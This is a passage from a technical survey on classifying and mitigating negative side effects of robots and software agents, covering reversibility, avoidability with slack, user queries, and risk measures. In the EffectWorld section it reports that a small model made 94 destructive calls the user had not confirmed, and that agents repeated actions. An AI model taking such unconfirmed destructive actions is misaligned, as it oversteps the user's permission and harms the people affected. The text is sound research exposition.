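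No search ran out of time, so more computing power wouldn't settle the unclassified cases. The method is fast because it considers only undo plans that involve the variables in the action's preconditions, so it misses plans that involve other variables. For the same reason, the budgets are upper limits, and an undo plan that needs less may exist. Anyone who uses such a tool for classification needs a third value, "unknown", besides reversible and irreversible, and it is cautious to treat unknown effects as irreversible.

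### Learning reversibility from recordings

All of these tests need a model of what each action does, which many agents lack. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn et al., 2021) proposes a way to estimate reversibility from recordings of an agent's past runs. A neural network is trained to predict which of two observations from the same run came first. The recording shows their order, so nobody has to label the data.

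Events that always occur in the same order probably have an irreversible step between them. Suppose the recordings yield 100 pairs of a whole vase and a broken one. The whole vase comes first in all 100, so the network learns to predict that order with certainty. In 100 pairs of an open and a closed door, the open door might come first in 52. The network can then predict the order little better than chance, which suggests that the agent can move freely between the two states.

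Grinsztajn and colleagues used the estimates either to teach the agent to avoid irreversible actions while it explores or to reject any action that looks too irreversible. They tested the approach on problems including Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes crates around a warehouse and can't retrieve one from a corner. In simple artificial tasks, their agents learned never to fail or cause side effects, without access to the reward function.

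The method suits the simple tasks because their irreversible actions are also the harmful ones. In most jobs, irreversible actions aren't always harmful. A robot that cooks eggs or posts letters does irreversible things all day, as its owner wants. The network's estimate also doesn't measure severity, so a permanent scratch under the table and a broken heirloom may get the same estimate.

The estimate can also be wrong, because it depends on what the recordings contain. If nobody repaints a marked wall on camera, the clean wall always comes first and the marks look irreversible, which makes the agent more careful than necessary. The opposite error is more dangerous. If somebody swaps the broken vase for an identical one between two tasks and the recording continues, it shows a broken vase followed by a whole one, and the network learns that the breakage is reversible. Training data with automatic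 resets carry this risk unless the researchers cut the recordings at each reset.

A visible clock causes a different problem, because the network can use it to put any two observations in order, which makes every action look irreversible. A battery gauge has a similar effect between charges. The method also needs examples, which for fragile objects means that an agent has to break some, perhaps in a simulator.

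### What tools declare about themselves

Software agents act through tools, which are functions such as "send email" or "delete event" that another program makes available to them. The developer of a tool usually knows what it does and could declare whether its effects are reversible. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting language models to tools, lets developers mark a tool as read-only, destructive, idempotent (repeating the same call changes nothing further) or open-world (able to affect things outside a closed system).

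*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) notes that the protocol treats these marks only as advisory hints. It also cites a census of 98,291 registered tools, in which Trofimov and Novikov found that developers often supply the hints but that the hints are too coarse to describe what a call does.

The word "destructive" is itself ambiguous. The 2025 versions of the specification contrast destructive updates with purely additive ones. Sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, so a developer could honestly mark it as non-destructive. Kovalenko and Redchych classify it as destructive, because the recipients have read the message and the sender can't take it back. Their definition is closer to what a user needs to know. They apply it in EffectWorld, a simulated office and shop in which every tool has one of four effects:

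| Effect | What the tool does | Examples | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes an answer without using stored data | Work out the date of "next Friday" | Skip the call if the answer is already known |
| Read | Looks at data without changing them | List emails, search products | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Move an event, add an item to the cart | Read the current data first |
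| Destructive | Deletes data, reaches other people or moves money | Send an email, place or cancel an order | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

Because each tool's effect is on record, a program can replay an agent's calls and find every destructive call the user had not confirmed. Kovalenko and Redchych ran this check on small open language models whose instructions stated the rules in plain words. One of them, Qwen3-4B, still made 94 unconfirmed deletions and sends in the main test.

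Further training on examples of correct behaviour raised the model's success rate on the office tasks from 53% to 99%. Success also rose from 52% to 81% on harder office tasks of kinds the model had not seen, and from 74% to 83% in the shop, whose tools were absent from the training data. The habit of asking for confirmation transferred less well, because the model had learned to associate it with particular tool names and lost much of it when the names changed. Adding the effect declarations to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

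So a correct declaration doesn't ensure that a model acts on it. An ordinary program could block every call marked as destructive until the user agrees, regardless of what the model has learned. This would still depend on the calls being marked correctly and on users reading the requests instead of clicking "yes" every time.

### Recovery after the harm is done

Sometimes an agent has to clean up damage that has already happened. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang et al., 2026) studies how well agents do this and what people want from them. In one example, an agent installs a routine software update from a server that criminals have taken over, and the computer becomes part of an attack on other machines. The agent could kill the malicious process, roll back the update, restore the whole system from a backup, or wipe the disk and start again. All four stop the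 attack, but they differ in speed, thoroughness and how much else they disturb.

Twenty people with programming skills first compared pairs of recovery plans and explained their choices. From the 40 responses, the researchers drew up eight criteria, including the plan's likelihood of success, its speed, its focus on the core problem, whether it causes new harm and whether it leaves decisions to the user. A larger group of 230 people then used the criteria to judge 1,130 pairs of plans. They tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans, even when those plans were less thorough and did less for long-term prevention. In scenarios about mental health support, they gave more weight to communication and the user's choice.

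Two people judged each of 130 pairs, and they often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was only 0.15. Li and colleagues see this as a sign that people have different values, which is plausible when a plan trades speed against thoroughness. But careless or confused answers would also produce a low kappa, and we can't tell from kappa alone which explanation is right. Either way, one person's judgment that a recovery was good enough is weak evidence that another person would agree.

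Li and colleagues built BackBench, a test set of 50 tasks on a simulated Linux desktop. Each task starts after the harm, which may be lost data, exposed personal information, a financial loss or a running malicious program. The agent has either 15 or 50 steps to repair it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the tasks in three ways. In the first, it worked alone. In the second, another language model used the eight criteria to choose the best of ten recovery plans. In the third, a small model trained on the 1,130 human judgments chose the plan. People then compared the results in pairs.

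They preferred the version with the trained model to Sonnet 4.5 alone about 67% of the time, and the version with the written criteria about 61% of the time. The advantage was clearest with the 15-step limit. These percentages compare recoveries with each other and don't measure how often the agent repaired the damage. Li and colleagues assume that something else has already detected the harm, which for many side effects is the harder part. They acknowledge that some harm is irreversible or needs resources the agent lacks, and their definition of a safe state requires the agent to repair the harm only as far as possible.

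### When an undo is not enough

The formal test is least reliable for the effects being classified here, because they usually come from things that the agent's model leaves out. In the box-pushing problem, the robot's state does not include dirt. If the robot pushes the box over the rug and then back, every variable in the model returns to its old value, so the action passes the test even though the rug is still dirty. Whoever classifies the effect needs to check that the model includes a variable for the damage before trusting a result of "reversible".

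When judging whether an effect can be undone, it is easy to forget what other people know. In one BackBench scenario, an agent posts a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a company's general chat channel instead of the accounting team's private one. The agent then deletes the message, checks that only the accounting team has access, posts the file in the right place and tells the people concerned what happened. This is a good recovery, and it leaves the chat system as it should be. But any colleague who opened the file in the meantime still knows what was in it, so the effect may be irreversible for the employees even though it is reversible for the company's records.

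An undo can also do damage. Pushing the box back across the rug leaves a second trail of dirt, and wiping a disk to remove a malicious program also deletes any files that aren't backed up. In EffectWorld, cancelling an order and giving a refund both undo something, but they are also destructive actions that need the user's confirmation. Repeating them can make things worse, since a second refund costs more money. In a separate study that Kovalenko and Redchych cite, Li (2026) gave advanced agents tasks in which the outcome of a first attempt was still uncertain or the same request arrived twice, and the agents repeated the action in 56% to 74% of cases. An evaluation of an undo should therefore include its side effects and the chance that it goes wrong.

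Many effects can also be undone only before a deadline, which the label "reversible" doesn't show. EffectWorld counts a change of delivery address as correctable, but this is true only until the parcel leaves the warehouse. The shopping example of Canonaco and colleagues distinguishes orders that have shipped from those that have not, but it treats this as an uncertain outcome of placing the order. It doesn't model the time that passes while the agent or the customer is busy with something else.

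The time people have to undo an effect depends on how soon they notice it, so a useful classification compares the deadline for undoing it with the usual delay before anyone finds out. For example, if a shop allows cancellations for an hour and an agent places an order by mistake at noon, a customer who reads her email in the evening will be too late to cancel and will have to send the item back.

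## Finding out whether an effect can be avoided

An owner who learns of damage too late to undo it will want to know whether the agent could have done its job without causing it. In the technical article, Saisubramanian and colleagues call a side effect avoidable in an environment E if the agent has some policy that completes the assigned task and meets this condition:

N(ζ, E) = 0 for every trajectory ζ that the policy can produce

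N(ζ, E) is the probability of the side effect on that trajectory. If no such policy exists, the effect is unavoidable.

Changing the surroundings or the agent can therefore change the classification. If the rug spans the width of the room, someone can make the dirt avoidable by rolling up the rug, which researchers call environment shaping, or by giving the robot an arm to lift and carry the box.

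The condition is strict because it covers every trajectory, however improbable. Suppose the robot slips once in 1,000 pushes and a fifth of its slips scratch the wall. If the best route takes 14 pushes along a wall, the probability of a scratch is about 14 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0028, or one trip in 360. If every other route also runs beside a wall, the scratch is classed as unavoidable, and so is dirt that appears on every trip. Because the same label covers effects with such different probabilities, it helps to also record the lowest probability that any policy can achieve.

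However, the definition allows the harmless policy to be much less efficient. Dirt on the rug counts as avoidable if a clean route exists, even one that takes ten times as long, and Saisubramanian and colleagues accept that a user might then prefer some dirt. Classifying an effect therefore requires finding out how inefficient a harmless policy would be, as well as whether one exists.

### Measuring the price of avoidance

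Saisubramanian and colleagues give an algorithm that settles both matters. It calculates the slack an agent needs to avoid the side effect altogether:

1. Find the best policy for the assigned task alone and note its expected cost.
2. Disable every action in every state where it can cause the side effect.
3. Look for the best policy again. If none can complete the task, return an infinite slack, which means that the effect is unavoidable.
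4. Otherwise, return the difference between the two costs.

Suppose the shortest route to the goal takes 10 steps and crosses four squares of rug, while the shortest clean route takes 14. With the rug squares disabled, the best policy costs 14 instead of 10, so the necessary slack is 4. A third route takes 12 steps and crosses two squares of rug. If each square carries a penalty of 5, the robot's choice depends on the slack as follows:

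| Slack the user accepts | Route | Squares of rug crossed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 10 steps | 4 | 20 |
| 2 steps | 12 steps | 2 | 10 |
| 4 steps | 14 steps | 0 | 0 |

The dirt is avoidable in all three rows, but a user who accepts only two extra steps will still find dirt on her rug after every trip. "Avoidable with 4 extra steps (40% more)" is therefore a more useful entry in a classification than "avoidable".

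Saisubramanian and colleagues prove that, when the effect is avoidable, their algorithm returns the smallest slack that allows the agent to avoid it. The second search finds the harmless policy with the smallest loss, so allowing any less loss would rule out every harmless policy. The proof assumes that the planner solves both problems exactly and that the harmful actions are known.

The smallest slack that removes all the harm isn't always the best choice. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a case where avoiding the side effect completely requires a slack of 50% of the task's expected value, while a slack of 25% leaves an expected penalty of 3. For a task that takes 100 minutes, removing those last 3 units of penalty would increase the time from 125 minutes to 150. Many users would prefer the 125-minute policy. The algorithm doesn't account for this trade-off, and an agent given the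 full slack will use it even if the improvement is tiny.

To test smaller allowances, the researchers gave agents between 40% and 100% of the calculated slack in problems with avoidable effects. The average penalty tended to fall as the slack increased, while the cost of the task rose only a little. With some kinds of feedback, the results were about the same at every level of slack, because the agent had learned too little about the harm to use the extra slack.

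Mistakes in the feedback also affect the algorithm's results. When a person stops the robot and chooses a different action, the robot treats every other action in that state as unacceptable. If some of those actions were harmless, disabling them may remove the only route that avoids the side effect, making it look unavoidable. Conversely, if a reviewer never objects to small marks, the actions that cause them stay enabled and the calculated slack may be too small.

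### When the planner rules out the detour

Once the slack is known, the agent needs a planner that can use it. Saisubramanian and colleagues use a lexicographic MDP, in which one objective takes priority over another. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) developed the model in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, with examples such as a driver who wants a short trip but also little manual driving.

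The planner converts the total slack δ into a limit for each state. It permits an action only if that action, followed by the best policy for the task, costs at most (1 − γ)δ more than the best action. Here γ is the discount factor. The limit ensures that the total loss stays within the slack even if the agent uses its whole allowance at every step forever, because

(1 − γ)δ × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ.

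A detour may add the cost of several steps at a single turning instead of spreading it out like this, and the limit can then forbid it. The following calculation is not from the article, but it uses the article's formula and settings, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a cost of 1 per step.

With discounting, the 10-step route costs 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁹, or about 8.03, and the 14-step route costs about 10.25. The algorithm therefore returns a slack of 2.22, which gives a limit of 0.05 × 2.22 = 0.11 in each state. But the first move away from the shortest routes makes the trip at least one step longer, which adds at least 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. This exceeds the limit, so the planner rules out that move, and with it the clean route that the algorithm found. Using the undiscounted slack of 4 raises the limit only to 0.20. The robot would need a slack of about 12 to take one extra step.

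The driving problem has the same difficulty. Slowing down for a puddle adds 1 to the cost immediately, so the formula permits it only if the slack is at least 20.

Yet penalties fell considerably in the experiments on both problems. If the test grids had offered harmless routes as short as the harmful ones, the planner could have found them without any slack, but then more slack would have made no difference. It seems more likely that the researchers' software applied the slack differently from the printed formula.

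This does not change whether the algorithm classifies an effect as avoidable, because the algorithm compares the total costs of two policies. But the calculation shows that an agent may keep causing an avoidable effect even after its user has granted enough slack, so continued damage is weak evidence that the effect is unavoidable. A planner that limits the expected cost of the whole policy, without dividing the slack among states, would not have this problem.

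### Tests with unavoidable effects

When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed every harmless path from the box-pushing floors, the algorithm could not return a finite slack, so they had to choose one. They chose 15% of the task's expected cost because the slack needed for avoidable effects had typically been no more than that. On a 10-step task, this would be 1.5 steps, too few for either of the longer routes in the table.

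Most kinds of feedback other than strict approval worked about as well as they had with avoidable effects. In learning by exploration, the agent tries actions in a simulator and receives the penalty for each. This worked as well as idealised feedback that gives exact penalties.

To give feedback by demonstration, a person performs the whole task a few times, and the agent assumes that its own action does harm wherever it differs from the person's. When effects were avoidable, this often left some of the harm in place. The agent learned nothing about states the person hadn't visited, and the demonstrated route could be longer than the slack allowed. When effects were unavoidable, demonstrations did as well as the other methods, possibly in part because there was less to gain. According to the article, a new policy may do little about unavoidable harm, for example if a rug covers the entire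 floor.

It is somewhat unclear how widely the researchers tested this. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020), an earlier conference paper on the same method, reported similar results for unavoidable effects in the driving problem. But the 2022 article reported no unavoidable effects in that problem, although both publications describe the same speeds, costs and penalties.

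The later statement fits the definition. The earlier one may have referred to splashes that the car can't avoid within its slack. A trip of 20 fast moves has a cost of 20, so a slack of 15% is 3, which lets the car slow down for three puddles but not for a fourth. The formal definition still counts the fourth splash as avoidable. Either way, the box-pushing floors are the only clear evidence of how the method performs when no harmless policy exists.

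### Asking which changes the user allows

The slack algorithm requires information about which actions do harm. A robot new to a building may know exactly what its actions change but not which changes people mind. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) proposes a test for this situation.

They describe the world by features such as the position of a box or the cleanliness of a carpet. The robot may change *free* features and must not change *locked* ones. It doesn't know what the user wants for the remaining, *unknown* features. It treats these as locked and looks for the best policy that never changes them, even temporarily.

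Zhang and colleagues write this search as a linear program. Each variable x(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the robot takes action a in state s. The program maximises the total reward, Σ x(s, a) r(s, a). It requires these counts to be consistent with the transition function, and x(s, a) to be 0 in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its original value.

In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and the others involve opening a door and perhaps moving a box that could hold something fragile. To find out which features matter, an algorithm locks different combinations and finds the best route for each:

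| Locked features | Best route | What the route changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Across the carpet | Carpet |
| Carpet | Move box 1 and open door 2 | Box 1 and door 2 |
| Carpet and box 1 | Move box 2 and open door 2 | Box 2 and door 2 |
| Carpet and both boxes | Walk around the boxes and open door 2 | Door 2 |
| Carpet and door 2 | None | – |

Four features appear in the last column, and there are 16 ways to lock some, all or none of them. The algorithm needs only these five calculations because each of the other 11 combinations leads to a result it already has. For example, locking only door 2 doesn't change the best route, which crosses the carpet anyway. The building also has a third box and a third door, but the best route never changes them, whatever the user allows, so the robot never has to ask about them.

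The table also shows that the dirty carpet is avoidable if the user permits the robot to open door 2 and unavoidable otherwise.

In the main method of the 2018 paper, the robot already has a safe policy and may ask the human one question, about at most k features, to look for a better one. It chooses the question with the smallest *maximum regret*, the most it could lose by not having asked something else. In their survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues instead describe the robot as asking the human when it has no safe policy.

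Suppose a robot knows a safe route that takes 20 minutes. Crossing carpet A would cut this to 12 minutes, and crossing carpet B would cut it to 15, but the robot can ask about only one of them. If it asks about A, the worst case is that A is locked and B is free. The robot then takes 20 minutes when it could have taken 15, a regret of 5 minutes. If it asks about B, the worst case is that B is locked and A is free. The robot then takes 20 minutes when it could have taken 12, a regret of 8 minutes. It should therefore ask about A.

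Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on 6-by-6 floors with carpets in random places. Their method always found a question with the smallest maximum regret and scaled much better than checking every possible question. A greedy method often did as well when the robot could ask about only a few features, but it fell behind as that number increased. Once the robot could ask about nearly all the unknown features, the choice of method hardly mattered.

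In all these trials, the researchers kept the left column and the top row free of carpets so that the robot had a safe route from the start. The results are evidence that the method chooses good questions, but none of the floors had an unavoidable side effect to detect.

### Proving that no safe policy exists

*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) addresses the case where no safe policy is known. In the paper, a robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists, and it tries to ask as few questions as possible.

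A robot that stands still changes nothing, so the researchers also require it to reach its goal. The discounted number of visits to goal states must reach a set threshold. Later visits count for less, so the threshold can also exclude very long detours. An effect that is avoidable under the formal definition may then count as unavoidable.

Suppose every route crosses the hall carpet and then either a red rug or a blue one. The robot needs permission for one of these sets of features:

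- hall carpet and red rug
- hall carpet and blue rug

If every set contains at least one locked feature, no safe policy exists. A locked hall carpet or two locked rugs would be enough to prove this.

To prove that a safe policy does exist, the robot uses sets that would block every route if all their features were locked:

- hall carpet
- red rug and blue rug

These blocking sets are minimal, so if every feature outside a set is free, freeing any one feature in it opens a route. The robot has a safe policy if every blocking set contains at least one feature that the user has said is free. Zhang and colleagues call both proofs set-cover problems because the answers the robot receives have to cover every set in a collection.

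The robot doesn't know in advance which proof will succeed, so it looks for questions that help with both. It starts with an estimate of how likely each feature is to be free. One of the two scoring rules in the paper adds two products for each feature:

- the probability that the feature is free, multiplied by the share of the remaining blocking sets that contain it
- the probability that the feature is locked, multiplied by the share of the remaining routes that need it

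If the hall carpet has a 50% chance of being free, its score is 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. A rug with a 60% chance of being free scores 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 × ½ = 0.5. The robot therefore asks about the hall carpet first and needs 1.7 questions on average. Under a simpler rule, the robot would pick the route most likely to be allowed and ask first about the feature on it most likely to be free. It would then begin with a rug and need 2.24 questions on average.

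The scoring rule works less well when a safe policy is unlikely. With a 90% chance that the hall carpet is free and a 10% chance for each rug, it still starts with the hall carpet and needs 2.71 questions on average. The researchers' second rule also uses the probability that a safe policy exists and an estimate of how many questions remain. It starts with the rugs, because finding both locked would show that no safe policy exists, and needs 2.09 questions on average.

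Both rules came close to the smallest possible number of questions on 6-by-6 floors with 10 to 14 carpets, and the second rule came closer. Calculating the optimal question took about 41 seconds with 14 carpets, far longer than either rule took. The pattern was similar on a 10-by-10 floor with 40 carpets, where the researchers gave the robot only 5 seconds to find relevant sets of features. Because the robot can't rely on incomplete sets for the proof, it solved the linear program to check whether a safe policy existed.

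When the robot proves that no safe policy exists, it stops and tells the human that it can't reach the goal safely. Saisubramanian and colleagues object in the survey that stopping is unsuitable if the agent is supposed to finish its task and keep unavoidable harm as low as possible. Their objection is fair when the only harm is a dirty rug, but stopping is the better default if the box may contain something irreplaceable.

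Stopping also gives the user a chance to reconsider. Her earlier answer meant she didn't want the rug dirty, but the robot hadn't told her that the alternative was to leave the box where it was. Once she knows this, she may unlock the rug or roll it up.

The test assumes that the user's feelings about one feature provide no information about the others, but someone who wants to protect one antique rug probably wants to protect another. Like the test for reversibility, it also misses any damage that the robot's model leaves out.

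Zhang and colleagues offer a way to relax the formal definition when actions have uncertain outcomes. A designer can limit the expected time the robot spends in unsafe states instead of requiring it to be zero. The robot that scratches the wall on one trip in 360 could then have an acceptable policy, provided the user agrees to the limit.

Their 2018 paper also relaxes the ban on temporary changes. A user may not mind an open door if the robot closes it before finishing, and the robot can ask about this separately. Without this option, the test would count opening the door as a violation even though the robot can undo it in one step.

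### Effects that stop the task

Exclusivity, the last property in the survey's table, also concerns how an effect relates to the task. To classify an effect by exclusivity, someone can run a planner from the state just after the damage and see whether it finds a way to the goal.

An unstable shelf beside the only doorway illustrates how the two properties combine:

| | The agent can still finish | The agent can't finish |
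|---|---|---|
| **Avoidable** | The robot dirties the rug, but there is a clean way round | The robot knocks over the shelf, which blocks the doorway; a wider turn would have missed it |
| **Unavoidable** | The rug fills the width of the room | Every route passes close to the shelf, and it falls on one pass in a hundred |

The case at the bottom right makes sense only because the shelf falls by chance. If the shelf fell every time the robot passed, the robot could never deliver the box.

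Exclusivity affects the choice of remedy. A blocked doorway stops the robot from completing its task, so its reward function already penalizes the accident, but the robot doesn't know that the shelf can fall. Once its model includes this, a planner whose only goal is to deliver the box will take the wider turn. A dirty rug doesn't affect the delivery, so besides knowing that it can dirty the rug, the robot needs a penalty or a rule against doing so. This may be why six of the ten methods in the survey's comparison deal only with effects that don't interfere with the task.

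The survey gives exclusivity only two values, but many effects slow the agent down without stopping it. Suppose the close turn takes 10 steps if the shelf stays up, and the wide turn takes 12. If the shelf falls, the robot can still use a second doorway, but going round to it takes an extra 20 steps. If the robot's model leaves out these extra steps, the slack algorithm calculates that avoiding the accident requires a slack of 2 steps. But if the shelf falls every time, the close turn takes 30 steps, so with a corrected model the wide turn is the best policy for the task itself and the necessary slack is 0.

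## Estimating how often an effect occurs and what triggers it

The slack the robot needs to avoid the unstable shelf depends on how often the shelf falls. If it falls on a fraction p of passes, the close turn takes 10 + 20p steps on average, while the wide turn takes 12. At one fall in a hundred passes, avoiding the accident requires a slack of 1.8 steps. At more than one fall in ten, the wide turn is faster on average, so the robot needs no slack.

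A rate of one in ten could mean that every building has a shelf that falls on a tenth of passes, or that a tenth of buildings have a shelf that falls every time. In their survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues distinguish these cases by frequency (how common the effect is over all uses) and stochasticity (how reliably its trigger produces it). Neither property covers a shelf that falls only after repeated knocks have loosened its screws. The trigger is then a history of actions, which many planning methods can't handle.

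### Rates across homes

Some side effects, according to the survey, are rare over all uses but frequent in a small subset of them. Suppose 10,000 homes each have a box-pushing robot that makes one trip a day, and 1% of all trips leave dirt on a rug. That average fits both of these cases:

| | Every home has dirt on 1% of trips | 1% of homes have dirt on every trip |
|---|---|---|
| Homes with dirt at least once in a year | About 9,700 | 100 |
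| How often an affected home has dirt | Three or four times a year | Every day |
| Chance of finding the problem with 300 trips in one home | 95% | 1% |
| Chance of finding it with one trip in each of 300 homes | 95% | 95% |

In the first case, the manufacturer has to change the robot's behaviour everywhere or accept the dirt. In the second, helping 100 owners move their rugs may be enough. The table also shows why a long test in one place is a poor substitute for short tests in many places. The vacuum cleaner that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor is an extreme example, because a test team whose members all sleep in beds could run it for years without seeing the problem.

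The survey adds that frequency depends on the agent's plan as well as its surroundings. A measured rate therefore applies only to the policy that produced it. If an update sends the robot along the wall to keep it off the rug, the old rates for dirt and scratches are both out of date.

### Rates per slip, per push and per trip

The survey's robot scratches the wall in 20% of its slips. The survey doesn't give a slip rate, so suppose the robot slips on 5% of its pushes. The chance of a scratch per push is then 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. If a trip includes 14 pushes beside the wall and the robot makes one trip a day, the same robot has all of these rates:

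| Unit | Chance of at least one scratch |
|---|---|
| One slip | 20% |
| One push | 1% |
| One trip | 1 − 0.99¹⁴ = 13% |
| One week | 1 − 0.99⁹⁸ = 63% |

A frequency estimate needs a unit, because an engineer who calls scratches rare and an owner who finds a new one most weeks may both be right.

An effect can be probabilistic under one description of its trigger and deterministic under another. If the trigger is "a slip", the scratch is probabilistic. But if the robot scratches the wall whenever it slips to the left and never otherwise, "a slip to the left" is a deterministic trigger. Some effects seem random only because nobody has recorded the condition that triggers them, possibly because the agent can't perceive it. Looking for such a condition before classifying an effect as probabilistic is worthwhile, because a robot can more easily avoid an effect when its trigger is known.

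### What a clean test shows

If each push has an independent 1% chance of scratching the wall, the probability that n pushes leave it unmarked is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so a tester needs about 300 pushes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one scratch.

If 300 pushes leave no scratch, the tester can't conclude that the robot is harmless. A robot with a 1% scratch rate would pass this test about one time in twenty, so the result only makes rates above roughly 1% implausible. In general, n clean trials give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n:

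| Rate the tester wants to rule out | Clean pushes needed | Time for one robot at 14 pushes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 59 years |

A fleet of 10,000 robots makes 300,000 pushes in just over two days. This is one reason rare effects are discovered after deployment, provided that owners notice and report the damage.

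The calculation assumes that the pushes are independent and that the test conditions match normal use. Three hundred pushes on a dry laboratory floor provide little information about pushes on a wet kitchen floor.

A tester who knows the trigger can avoid most of this work by causing the trigger deliberately. If each slip has a 20% chance of causing a scratch, 14 slips on an oiled floor give a 95% chance of seeing at least one scratch. The tester still has to measure the slip rate on ordinary floors, but this is easier because 300 pushes there should include about 15 slips.

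The same arithmetic applies to the label "deterministic". One slip without a scratch refutes it, but even if all 14 slips end in a scratch, the true rate could still be as low as 81%, since 0.81¹⁴ is about 0.05.

### Learning about rare effects from feedback

In the approval method that Saisubramanian and colleagues tested, the agent asks about each combination of state and action at most once. One answer is enough for dirt on a rug, which appears every time, but may not be enough for the scratched wall, which happens only when the robot slips. A reviewer who knows that the robot sometimes slips can object to a push beside the wall before any accident, while one who judges only what happened will approve 99 of every 100 such pushes.

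If the agent asks this second reviewer about 500 different pushes beside the wall, it will record about five as harmful and 495 as harmless. A statistical model trained on these answers may treat the five objections as noise, or it may classify those five squares as dangerous and their neighbours as safe. Asking repeatedly about the same kind of push would give a better estimate, but it would use up the reviewer's patience on a rare event.

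The survey's comparison of ten mitigation methods reflects this difficulty. It lists six as suited to frequent effects and eight as suited to deterministic ones, and in each case it lists the rest as suited to either kind. None of the ten is specifically for rare or probabilistic effects.

### Why an expected penalty is not enough

An expected penalty can hide a rare disaster, so it is a poor guide for choosing between a rare severe harm and a constant trivial one. Suppose one route leaves a small mark on every trip, with a penalty of 5, and another topples a glass cabinet on one trip in 200, with a penalty of 1,000. Both have an expected penalty of 5, so a planner that minimises expected penalties would rank them equally. If the cabinet fell on one trip in 250, the expected penalty of that route would drop to 4 and the planner would choose it. With daily trips, the household would have a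 77% chance of losing the cabinet within a year.

The expected penalty is the right figure to compare if the penalties are repair costs and a manufacturer pays them for thousands of homes, because the losses average out. This reasoning fails when one household bears the whole loss, or when no payment can make up for the harm.

Two alternatives use more of the distribution. A *chance constraint* limits the probability of an event, for example by requiring that the cabinet fall on no more than 0.1% of trips. A *risk measure* summarises the bad outcomes. A common one is conditional value at risk, which is the average penalty over a chosen share of the worst cases:

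| Measure | Small mark on every trip | Cabinet falls on 1 trip in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty | 5 | 5 |
| Probability of a severe effect | 0 | 0.5% |
| Average penalty over the worst 10% of trips | 5 | 50 |
| Average penalty over the worst 1% of trips | 5 | 500 |

The chance constraint only requires deciding what counts as severe, not setting a penalty. But it treats one fallen cabinet the same as a whole wall of them if both are in the same category. The risk measure distinguishes them but requires numerical penalties. Both methods need a trustworthy estimate of the probability, and a tester would have to watch about 600 trips for a 95% chance of seeing the cabinet fall once. Khlaaf's hazard index avoids some of this false precision by giving frequency as a letter.

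A limit per trip can also allow more accidents than it seems to. With daily trips, a 0.1% chance per trip becomes a 31% chance of toppling a cabinet at least once in a year. If the limit applies to the average over all homes, the robot can meet it while toppling a cabinet on every trip in one home out of a thousand.

### When the trigger is a history

So far, each push has had the same chance of doing damage regardless of what came before it, which makes the effect Markovian. A classifier can test whether an effect is Markovian by finding two runs that reach the same state and action by different routes and checking whether the harm is the same.

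*Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023 conference paper) describes a version of the box-pushing problem in which the severity of the side effect depends on the robot's history. The effect is mild if the robot has dirtied up to 25% of the rug by the end of its task and severe if it has dirtied more. On a rug of 20 squares, dirtying up to five squares is a mild effect, and dirtying a sixth makes the overall effect severe. No fixed penalty per square can represent this, because the harm of dirtying a square depends on how many are already dirty.

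In principle, a designer can make any such effect Markovian by adding the relevant history to the state. But recording which of 20 squares are dirty multiplies the number of states by 2²⁰, or about a million. Counting the dirty squares would multiply it by only 21, but the designer would have to know in advance that only the count matters.

Srivastava and colleagues instead learn a compact summary of the history in three steps:

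1. The agent collects trajectories by mostly following its fastest plan and sometimes acting at random. Someone labels each complete trajectory as having no side effect, a mild one or a severe one.
2. An algorithm learns a *finite-state controller*, a small machine that moves between a fixed number of nodes as the trajectory unfolds and outputs a severity label at the end. Its inputs are simple true-or-false facts, such as whether the car is at a puddle, whether pedestrians are nearby and whether the speed is high.
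3. A planner treats each pair of controller node and ordinary state as a single state. It solves a linear program that looks for the best policy for the task, subject to the slack and a limit on each severity category.

The learning step uses expectation-maximisation. The labels don't show which node the controller should be in at each moment, so the algorithm alternates between estimating the likely nodes and adjusting the controller to fit them.

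With eight nodes, the controller labelled 91% of the box-pushing trajectories correctly after training on only 75. In the driving problem, a seven-node controller trained on 300 trajectories was 89% accurate. With four nodes, accuracy was about 67% in both problems. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Srivastava's thesis describes running the learning algorithm ten times and keeping the controller that did best on the test set, which should have been used only for the final evaluation.

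The researchers then set the limits for mild and severe effects to zero and simulated each policy 10,000 times. In the driving problem, an effect was mild if the car drove fast through puddles for more than a quarter of its route, and severe if it did so near pedestrians.

| Problem | Policy | Trips with a mild effect | Trips with a severe effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box-pushing | Fastest plan | 2% | 95% |
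| Box-pushing | New planner, 15% slack | No solution | No solution |
| Box-pushing | New planner, 20% or 25% slack | 0 | 0 |
| Driving | Fastest plan | 0 | 100% |
| Driving | New planner, 15% to 25% slack | 0 | 0 |

By the 3/n rule, a clean record over 10,000 runs puts the true rate below about 0.03%. This is strong evidence for these two grids, and it doesn't depend on the controller's accuracy because the simulations checked the real side effects rather than the predicted ones.

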